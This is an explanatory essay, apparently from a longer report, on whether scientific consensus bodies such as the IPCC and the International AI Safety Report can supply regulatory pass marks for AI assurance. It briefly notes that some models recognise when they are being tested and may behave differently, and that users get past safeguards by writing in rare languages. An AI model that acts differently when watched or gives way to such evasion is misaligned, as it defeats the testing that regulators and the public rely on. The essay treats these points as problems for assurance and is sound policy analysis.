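# Scientific consensus reports as a source of criteria for AI assurance

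## What a consensus assessment is and what a regulator needs from one

A consensus assessment is a report in which a convened group of experts states what the research on a subject shows, how sure they are of it and where they disagree. Governments have long obtained such reports on climate change from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, they have backed similar work on artificial intelligence. The best-known result is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, such as writing text, generating images or operating a computer.

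Regulators may soon want something harder to supply from reports of this kind. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills on advanced AI in the US Congress, one of them still a discussion draft (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. California's law, SB 53, is lighter. Companies design their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims about it. Even so, in *Trust but Verify*, a study of that law for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

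An official with the power to block a system must decide whether to allow it. There is no accepted standard for showing that an advanced AI system is aligned, meaning that it has the behaviour, goals and values its makers intend. This gap is already a practical problem in medicine. *Alignment Plausibility (2026)*, a paper on AI in healthcare, treats alignment to positive outcomes as the central question for a regulator deciding whether a health product is safe and effective.

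Developers have not filled the gap themselves. In its safety framework, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the evidence behind this part of the framework at 10%, because the company had neither defined those levels nor set out a process for showing that it had reached them. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Such a body might do better, but companies would then be writing the test that they have to pass. An international group of scientists, answerable to no single company or country, looks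 like a better source for a standard, if it can produce one.

### Assurance and safety cases

A standard of this sort is part of assurance, the process of establishing, with evidence others can check, that a system performs as intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) takes its account of assurance from systems engineering. Somebody has to specify the desired behaviour, check that the specification describes the right system to build (validation), design and build the system, and then check that the result meets the specification (verification). A failure at any stage undermines the rest. For example, a system can fully meet its specification and still be the wrong system to build.

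Current practice fails to meet the clause about evidence others can check more often than any other. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), what companies publish rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

One established way to organise such evidence is the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the method. In their view, an engineer's safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until decommissioning, whereas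 the AI versions mostly justify a release after the fact, on the ground that testers found nothing wrong. They also object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases developed under goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator sets the aim and the developer argues that a particular design achieves it.

The objection is a good argument against a rulebook that prescribes techniques. It is a weaker argument for regulating without a standard, because whoever reads the safety case must still decide whether the remaining risk is "acceptably" low, and the argument in the safety case cannot establish what "acceptably" means.

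### Surveys, research agendas and criteria

People tend to use "consensus" for at least three kinds of document that expert groups produce. A survey of findings describes what researchers know, a research agenda lists what they should investigate next, and a set of criteria states requirements that a regulator can apply to the system at hand.

In their survey of the evidence, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. In their agenda, Casper and Mindermann call for more uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model, paired with "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk". A criterion for the same risk might require that, in an uplift study of at least 200 novices, those using the model complete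 no more than 5 percentage points more of a harmless stand-in task than those using only the internet (the figures here are invented). A developer whose model exceeded that limit could not release it without further safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and Casper and Mindermann describe their text as "not a policy document". A regulator who had read both texts would be much better informed about biological risk but would still have no rule for deciding whether to grant a developer permission.

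### The four parts of a criterion

The invented rule specifies a property to measure (how much the model helps a novice), a test method (the uplift study), a pass mark (5 points) and a consequence (no release without further safeguards). The regulator needs all four to use the rule. Scientists can contribute to each of them, but to very different degrees.

Choosing the property is largely a value judgment about which harms count. Whether the property is definite enough to measure is a scientific question, and alignment is poorly defined for this purpose. In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, the relevant intentions can belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system could easily be aligned with its developer's wishes and at odds with its users', and experiments can't settle whose intentions a regulator should protect.

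*Alignment Plausibility* avoids the difficulty by defining the property in terms of how the developer worked. Under its proposed standard, a developer must show that its procedures for specifying a system's values, training the system towards them and overseeing its behaviour are all consistent with safe outcomes, with supporting evidence from before and after deployment. The claim covers the finished product, including its guardrails and interface, and not only the underlying model, which is sensible because patients use the product. But the proposal sets no pass mark. What developers must show will depend partly on "the expectations of regulators", and regulators are the ones who need a standard.

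The test method is the most scientific of the parts, because researchers can investigate its main issue, validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers claim it measures. A multiple-choice examination may reward shortcuts instead of the ability it is meant to measure, and some models can now recognise that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Mature safety-critical industries often work to numerical reliability thresholds, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a general-purpose AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

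Setting the pass mark involves both science and values, and the two are easily confused. Researchers can estimate how much harm to expect at each level of the measured property, but whoever picks the level is deciding how much harm is tolerable, for what benefit, and who may bear it. Bengio and colleagues observe that acceptable thresholds may differ between regions, that companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, and that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some companies describe their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the danger from models and other technologies already available. Marginal risk is partly a measurement, but it also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If each new model may add a little to the risk from its predecessors, a series of small increases could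 add up to a risk that nobody would have approved all at once.

Legislators and officials should decide what happens when a product fails to meet a criterion. The result might be a ban, extra safeguards or just a report, and the right pass mark depends on which it is. Weak evidence may justify asking a company for more information, but it would be a poor reason to keep a useful product off the market.

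### What 300 clean trials can support

A short calculation shows how far data can take a regulator towards a pass mark. Suppose a tester gives a system n independent tasks drawn at random from real use, and the system fails none of them. Call its true failure rate p. The chance of getting through one task without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all n is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would be a one-in-twenty event:

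(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the solution is close to 3/n. For n = 300, the approximation gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.99%. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to the statistician Hanley and present it for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. They took published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no vascular injury had led to death or the loss of a limb, and calculated the highest rate of such injuries compatible with each series. These rates ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. Drug regulators apply the rule to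 side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can then overstate the true frequency, because 3/n is the highest rate compatible with the data, not a best guess.

The result is also more fragile than it looks. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The bound is also valid only if the tester reports every run. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but a developer who repeated the 300 trials ten times and published only the best run would have about a 40% chance of being able to report no failures.

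The calculation does not show that 1% is the right place to stop. With 3,000 clean trials the tester could have said "below 0.1%", and with 30 only "below 10%". Whether 1% is good enough depends on facts the trials don't measure, beginning with how often people will use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. At a million queries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are clumsy translations, but not if they encourage self-harm. To support a bound of one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean trials.

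The definition of failure is also a choice. The same paper runs 90 prompts through each model for a total of 9,000 answers, and computes a separate failure rate for each of several definitions of failure. If a regulator set a 1% pass mark but let the developer define failure, the developer would control much of the decision. The same would be true if the regulator left the confidence level open, because raising it from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials without a failure needed for the 1% bound from about 300 to about 460.

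All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester might run all 300 tasks in English, in which the system never fails, while a tenth of its real users write in a language in which it fails one time in five. The true failure rate would then be 2%, twice the bound the tester reported, even though the calculation was correct. This example is hypothetical, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was uncommon in its training data. Repeating the same prompts doesn't help much. Nine thousand clean answers to 90 prompts would reveal a lot about those prompts, but would still cover only 90 of all the things people might ask.

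Statisticians can correct for a known mismatch between test cases and deployment. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) examines the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a kind of failure that testing has not. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately drew test cases from a distribution biased by length, then weighted each case by how much more or less often it would occur in deployment. This gave them a valid bound on that chance for deployment. The method requires knowing both distributions. Before release, a regulator has only a forecast of how people will use a general-purpose system, and no weighting can recover a type of use that the tests left out. Malicious users add to the problem because they search for inputs that make the system fail. In one competition cited by Casper and Mindermann, participants found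 over 60,000 exploits against the safety guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use.

The quality of the search for harm matters as well as its size. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients were studied and for how long. A regulator could ask an AI developer almost the same questions. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case for its safety. That seems right, and it means that even a well-chosen failure rate would be only part of a criterion for alignment.

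### How an outside document acquires legal force

A scientific consensus report gains legal force only when a law, or a decision by the parties to a treaty, names it and attaches a duty to it. This is called adoption by reference, and much ordinary safety law depends on it. For example, a private association writes the National Electrical Code, and American states make it law by adopting an edition.

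Drafters who refer to an outside document in a law have to decide whether to name a fixed edition or include later revisions. A fixed edition leaves the decision with the legislature but goes out of date, which is a serious drawback in a field where capabilities change from month to month and major statutes take years. An open-ended reference stays current but lets the experts change the law without a vote. A milder law may oblige a regulator to take the document into account, or presume that a company following it has complied, while leaving the company free to prove compliance some other way.

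For a law to usefully adopt a text by reference, the text must state requirements that developers can follow. If a statute cited a survey of AI risks, developers would learn from it what researchers know, but not what they had to do. Experts could specify the property to be tested and the test for it, and leave a legislature or regulator to set the pass mark and the consequences of passing or failing, so that each decides what it is competent to decide.

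Eight cases are relevant to whether that division of labour can work for AI. The IPCC writes both assessments that set no rules and inventory guidelines that do. The International AI Safety Report is the leading survey of AI risks, and the Singapore Consensus is its counterpart for research priorities. The ten principles for AI agents, added to the Singapore Consensus in 2026, move that research agenda towards practice. The United Nations scientific panel on AI matters because its mandate is global, and the EU's code of practice matters because legislation there already needs criteria. In radiation protection, separate bodies handle the evidence, the dose limits and the standards. At the Asilomar meeting of 1975, scientists proposed rules for gene-splicing experiments before they knew how dangerous the experiments were.

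## The IPCC: assessment reports that set no rules, and inventory guidelines that do

The United Nations set up the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments, which are its members, what researchers know about climate change. The IPCC relies on volunteer experts. One working group covers the physical science, another covers impacts and adaptation, and a third covers ways to limit warming (mitigation). A separate task force develops methods for measuring emissions. People who propose an IPCC for AI tend to have the working groups in mind. For example, Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should learn from how the working groups reach agreement. The task force gets much less attention, but its manuals are closer to what a regulator needs because a treaty decision obliges countries to use them.

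### How the IPCC makes an assessment

Governments control the start and end of an assessment, and scientists do most of the work in between. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), an assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts nominated by governments and observer organisations, among others, draft an outline. The Panel, the full meeting of member governments, then decides whether to commission the report and agrees its scope, schedule and budget.

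The elected officers of each working group choose the authors, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply. The officers must aim for a range of scientific views and normally include at least two authors from developing countries. Expert reviewers comment on the first draft, and then experts and governments have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft. Each chapter is overseen by two to four review editors, who must not have written or reviewed the material. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the written comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can look up what a government asked for and how the authors responded.

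When a report is finished, governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This is the short document that most officials and journalists read. Governments then only have to accept the long chapters behind it, which means agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating its wording. The summary must be consistent with the chapters. After acceptance, authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to bring them into line with the summary, which gives the negotiated text some influence over the scientific one.

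As Bommasani describes the process, IPCC authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree or establish that they can't. They don't vote on findings. Under the IPCC's procedures, they should set out the competing views and the arguments for each where serious disagreement remains.

### Neutral on policy, explicit about uncertainty

The IPCC usually describes its reports as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Authors may estimate what a policy would achieve and cost, but may not recommend it.

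In practice they often manage this with conditional statements. The Sixth Assessment's volume on physical science (2021) estimated that, from the start of 2020, humanity could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 400 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance. A government can see from these figures what each chance of success would require, but it has to decide for itself whether an even chance is good enough. A regulator faces the same question when choosing a pass mark.

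The authors also have a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, with two scales. Confidence is a judgment in words, from very low to very high. It depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how far the experts and studies agree. Likelihood is a probability, and authors use it when they can quantify the uncertainty. The main terms are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
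| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. An outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should choose the most precise term that their evidence supports. In 2013, the Fifth Assessment used an additional term, "extremely likely" (95–100%), for its finding that human influence had been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century.

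This vocabulary would be useful in any field where experts disagree, but none of its terms is a pass mark. If experts judged it "likely" that a dam would survive a flood, the chance of collapse could be as high as one in three. That might be an acceptable basis for deciding where to do more research, but nobody would license the dam on that basis.

### Who chose 1.5°C and 2°C

Politicians, not IPCC scientists, chose the warming limits of 1.5°C and 2°C. European environment ministers adopted 2°C as a ceiling in 1996, and countries accepted it at the UN climate talks in Cancún in 2010. Small island states, some of which could lose much of their territory to the sea, pressed for 1.5°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

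The reports did inform these choices. In a note on how UN climate decisions have used its work, the IPCC (2018) lists the 2011 decision that opened the negotiations leading to the Paris Agreement, under which the Fifth Assessment was to inform the talks. Countries also named the IPCC's assessments and special reports as material for a review of the long-term temperature goal.

Governments first wrote the 1.5°C figure into the Paris Agreement, and at the same meeting invited the IPCC to report on what that much warming would mean. The special report, published in 2018, projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. That is a strong reason to prefer the lower limit, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend to keep warming to 1.5°C rather than 2°C.

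However, the line between informing and prescribing is less clear than the slogan suggests. The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) tabulated the emission cuts that various studies found compatible with different concentrations of greenhouse gases. For the most ambitious level, developed countries would have to cut emissions to 25–40% below their 1990 level by 2020. In its note, the IPCC describes negotiators using this range as a reference point and calls it the range of "desired" reductions. The range was conditional on choosing that concentration, but within a few years people were treating it as a target.

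### Guidelines for counting emissions

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target. Other countries can judge whether it is meeting that target only if everyone counts emissions in roughly the same way. The IPCC's Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories writes the counting methods, and countries must use its *2006 IPCC Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*.

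Most of the methods build on one equation:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is the amount of something people do, such as the litres of diesel they burn or the number of cattle they keep. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit of activity releases. A country rarely has to measure emissions directly, which would be impractical for sources as numerous as cattle.

The guidelines offer three tiers of methods. In tier 1, a country multiplies its activity data by a default factor from the guidelines. In tier 2, it generally uses factors that reflect its own conditions. In tier 3, it uses detailed models or measurements.

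Take a country with a million dairy cows. Suppose that the default factor is 100 kg of methane per cow per year (a round number for illustration). Tier 1 gives

1,000,000 × 100 kg = 100,000 tonnes of methane.

For tier 2, the country works out the factor from what its cows eat:

emission factor = energy in daily feed × share turned into methane × 365 ÷ 55.65

The last number is the energy content of methane, in megajoules per kilogram. If the average cow eats feed containing 300 megajoules a day, and 6.5% of that energy becomes methane, the factor is 300 × 0.065 × 365 ÷ 55.65, or about 128 kg. The estimate for the same herd is now about 128,000 tonnes, 28% more than under tier 1. A country could honestly report either figure, so it could change its apparent emissions considerably just by switching tiers. The rules on when to use each tier, and on recalculating earlier years after a change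 of method, therefore matter as much as the equation.

The guidelines direct effort to where errors would do the most damage. A country ranks its sources by size and identifies the "key categories", the largest ones that together account for 95% of its total. It should use the better methods for these categories and can normally use tier 1 for the rest.

### From tonnes of methane to CO2 equivalent

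To add methane to carbon dioxide, a country needs an exchange rate. The usual one is the global warming potential (GWP). Scientists take a kilogram of a gas released today, add up the extra heat it traps over a chosen period, and divide by the result for a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In the Fifth Assessment, the authors put the 100-year value for methane at 28. The tier 1 herd therefore emits

100,000 tonnes × 28 = 2.8 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

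Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Methane therefore counts for more when the comparison covers a shorter period. Over 20 years, the same assessment gives a value of 84, and the herd's emissions become 8.4 million tonnes. The values for both periods come from physics, but the choice between them depends on how much weight a government gives to warming in the next two decades compared with later warming.

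Countries have settled on a 100-year time horizon. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a page by the secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement), describes the 100-year GWP as the default. The page traces its use to an early decision that countries "may" report in these terms, with values from a 1994 IPCC special report.

Even with the period fixed, the Fifth Assessment gives more than one value for methane. The value is 30 for methane from fossil sources, which leaves extra carbon dioxide behind when it breaks down, and 34 if the calculation includes some of the effects of warming on the carbon cycle. A rule that cited "the value in the Fifth Assessment" would therefore be ambiguous. At Glasgow in 2021, countries settled on 28 by naming the table to use and excluding its separate value for fossil methane.

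### How a treaty decision makes the methods binding

The Paris Agreement makes the IPCC's inventory guidelines binding, which the IPCC can't do itself. Article 13 requires countries to prepare their inventories with methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties to the agreement have also agreed on.

The parties adopted decision 18/CMA.1 at Katowice in 2018. Its annex, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), provides that each party "shall use the 2006 IPCC Guidelines" and similarly requires the 100-year warming potentials from the Fifth Assessment. This is adoption by reference, in which a few words give legal force to several volumes of technical instructions. An earlier decision, UNFCCC (2013), had already required developed countries to use a set of reporting guidelines and IPCC warming potentials for inventories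 due from 2015.

For both the methods and the warming potentials, the drafters chose a fixed edition, and a later version becomes mandatory only when the Parties agree on it together. The IPCC published a refinement of the guidelines in 2019, but its use is still voluntary. The mandatory edition is now twenty years old. That may be acceptable for cattle and cement, whose chemistry doesn't change much, but a test that old would be of little use for AI.

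The annex's requirements vary in strength. Countries "shall" use methods from the guidelines, "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier for key categories, and "may" use national methods that better fit their circumstances, provided that they explain those methods and that the methods are consistent with the guidelines. A country without the resources for a higher tier may use tier 1 but must document why.

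The parties also set numerical cut-offs. A country may leave a source out of its estimates if the source's likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total (not counting land use and forestry) or 500,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, whichever is lower. For a country that emits 400 million tonnes, the limit is 200,000 tonnes. All the sources it leaves out must together stay below 0.1% of the total, which is 400,000 tonnes for the same country. Developing countries that need flexibility get limits twice as high, and they may define key categories as those making up 85% of emissions instead of 95%. The parties chose the factor of two by deciding how much accuracy to give up for wider participation, not from a scientific finding.

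In the terms used above for AI criteria, the guidelines specify a property and a test method in enough detail for officials to apply. They contain no pass mark for a country's emissions, because each country sets its own target. The consequences are also mild. Countries report every two years and experts review their reports, but the annex requires the system to be "non-punitive", and reviewers may not question a developing country's claim that it needs flexibility. The guidelines are therefore a good precedent for experts writing a measurement standard that governments then make compulsory, but a much weaker one for experts deciding what is safe enough.

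Perhaps surprisingly, governments also negotiate the summary for policymakers, which binds nobody, more closely than the inventory guidelines. Under the IPCC's procedures, they negotiate every line of the summary, but adopt only the overview chapter of the guidelines section by section and accept the remaining chapters without detailed negotiation. One likely reason is that technical details such as the energy content of cattle feed attract little political attention. Another is that governments can object again when the treaty parties decide whether to adopt the methods.

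### Government pressure on the summaries

Because governments approve the summary by consensus, a single delegation can hold up a sentence. Even earlier, when governments settle a report's outline, some have objected to terms such as "fossil fuel", which oil producers preferred to keep out of the discussion.

In 2014, the economist Robert Stavins published an unusually detailed complaint in an open letter to the working group's leaders. Stavins had helped lead the Fifth Assessment's chapter on international cooperation and took part in the approval of the matching section of the summary. The letter described governments removing almost 75% of that section's text because they could all agree only on wording that made no government uncomfortable. At the same session, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, a sensitive matter for countries negotiating over who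 should cut emissions most.

Katharine Mach and three colleagues tested the wider complaint in 2016 by comparing drafts of summaries with the approved versions. They found that the text generally grew during government review and approval, by 17–53% across recent assessments. In the one summary they followed through every stage, the authors had made most of the changes before the final session began, largely for clarity and rigour. Some of the researchers had helped to run an IPCC working group, so they weren't disinterested, but they published their counts and the drafts are available to check.

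The two accounts are compatible. Mach and colleagues note that summaries shrank where the politics were most sensitive and governments failed to agree, as Stavins described. The deleted material survived in the underlying chapters, so the damage to a survey of findings is probably limited. It would be worse for a list of criteria, because a delegation would want to delete a pass mark that its country's companies would fail, and a regulator can't enforce a criterion that survives only in a background chapter.

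### Do the assessments understate the risk?

Some critics think the scientists are too cautious even before governments see the text. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and dispassion, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

Sea level is their best example. The Fourth Assessment projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the last decade of this century, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because scientists couldn't yet quantify it. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave compared earlier IPCC projections with satellite data. The sea had been rising by about 3.2 mm a year, 60% faster than the best estimate of 2 mm, but temperatures had closely followed the projections.

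Defenders can reply that the Fourth Assessment disclosed the omission and warned readers not to take the top of the range as an upper bound. Other errors overstated warming or its effects. The First Assessment (1990) projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued on their course, but the actual rate over the following decades was nearer 0.2°C, partly because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than assumed. A well-known error in the 2007 report on impacts was the claim that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues found in 2020 that 14 of 17 temperature projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007 were consistent with what happened, once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other drivers of warming.

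The evidence suggests that the IPCC's headline ranges look more reassuring than they should when they leave out processes that scientists know to be dangerous but can't yet model. It doesn't support the broader charge that the IPCC understates everything. The Sixth Assessment Report partly corrected the problem by giving a likely range for sea level rise and adding that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Anyone writing AI criteria by consensus would need a similar caveat, since some of the most serious AI risks are also the hardest to quantify.

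### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

At an IPCC meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for the three main volumes of the seventh assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget.

The dispute is over whether all three volumes should be ready for the "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of collective progress, which next concludes in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them ready by then, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports their argument that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part.

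Some of that case is reasonable. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. By the end of the Addis Ababa session, governments had narrowed the timetable to four options. Under all four, only the volume on physical science would appear before the technical phase ends. Two options would deliver the other volumes later in 2028, and two would push at least one into 2029. The volumes on impacts and on mitigation, which bear most directly on what governments should do, are the most likely to arrive late. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, warns that countries may have to plan the next phase of climate action without an agreed view on important questions, such as how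 far some warming is reversible.

Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed a budget for 2027 at a resumed session that ended on 4 December, but put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called the outcome encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the official announcement "misleading" because work can continue only "under very difficult conditions".

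Governments have agreed more easily on technical methods, at least at one meeting. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, governments meeting in October 2025 were already deadlocked over the timetable but still approved the outline and work plan for a 2027 methodology report on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The treaty parties will have to decide separately whether to make any of those methods compulsory.

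Skea warned in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. They will now miss that deadline. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later reports will get them without persuading anyone, because the IPCC decides by consensus and failing to agree on a timetable delays the reports.

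## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't need governments' approval, so they can't delay it as they have delayed the IPCC's seventh assessment. It originated at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments backed an international assessment of what researchers know about the most capable AI systems. Britain, the host, chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul, and the first full report in January 2025.

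By the autumn, Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) issued two short "key updates" to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, one in October on capabilities and risks and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full report came out on 3 February 2026. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which other bodies were expected to cover.

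### Who decides the content

The chair and an independent writing team of more than 30 people have full discretion over the text. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to senior advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's role as "technical feedback only", so a government's nominee can't remove a sentence they object to.

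The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to develop more like an ordinary technology. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report covers, reviewed the draft. The secretariat is based at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

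Twenty-nine nations each nominated a member of the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 29 nations include China but not the United States, where developers built nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024.

The IPCC's line-by-line approval is slow and exposes the text to political pressure, but it also commits governments. A negotiator can point to a sentence in an IPCC summary and remind another country that its delegation accepted it. Negotiators can't use the AI report this way because, according to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of the chair. But without line-by-line approval, the report came out about two months after its cut-off for evidence, and no delegation could delete an awkward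 finding.

This trade-off suits a regulator as long as the report serves as background. If a company challenged a pass mark in court, the regulator could cite the report as the considered opinion of many experts, but not as something governments had agreed to. The AI report's account of its process also mentions no public record of reviewers' comments like the IPCC's. Without one, outsiders would struggle to learn what changes a company or government had requested.

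The report's authority also depends heavily on its chair, Yoshua Bengio, who has strong views. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, he described an "unprecedented threat" and accused AI companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions". The report is much more restrained. It describes experts as divided on whether AI could escape human control, and concludes that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to do so. This difference suggests that Bengio hasn't simply imposed his own view on the writers, although the serious incidents that occurred between the report and the speech may also help explain it.

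### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the report to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to those risks. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

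Some simple arithmetic shows how far evidence can help. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss that a safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. On average, the safeguard is worth its cost if

p × e × L > C.

Suppose the potential loss L is $10 billion and the safeguard's cost C is $100 million (both figures are invented). A safeguard that would prevent the whole loss is worth its cost if the probability p exceeds 1%, and one that would prevent only a tenth of the loss is worth it if p exceeds 10%. Weak evidence is therefore not automatically a reason to wait, since a danger with a 2% probability would justify the fully effective safeguard even though scientists would not call that danger established.

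Researchers can narrow the range for p and e, and the report collects their findings. L and C are harder to settle by research because they include harms and benefits to different people, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them. Bengio and colleagues leave that decision to others. They describe current policies and any evidence on whether they work, but treat recommendations as "outside the scope of this work".

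AI companies have had to choose their own default for when they can't tell whether a model is dangerous. In the first key update, Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models released with extra safeguards in 2025 because their developers couldn't rule out a danger. A regulator could make the same default a rule, requiring developers to treat a model as above the threshold unless they can show it is below.

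Another option is to make rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Stephen Casper, who helped write the 2026 report, argued for this with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They warned that companies can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco firms did. A duty to disclose test results or report incidents is much less burdensome than a ban, so a government can justify it at a much lower p.

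### What tests and safeguards can show

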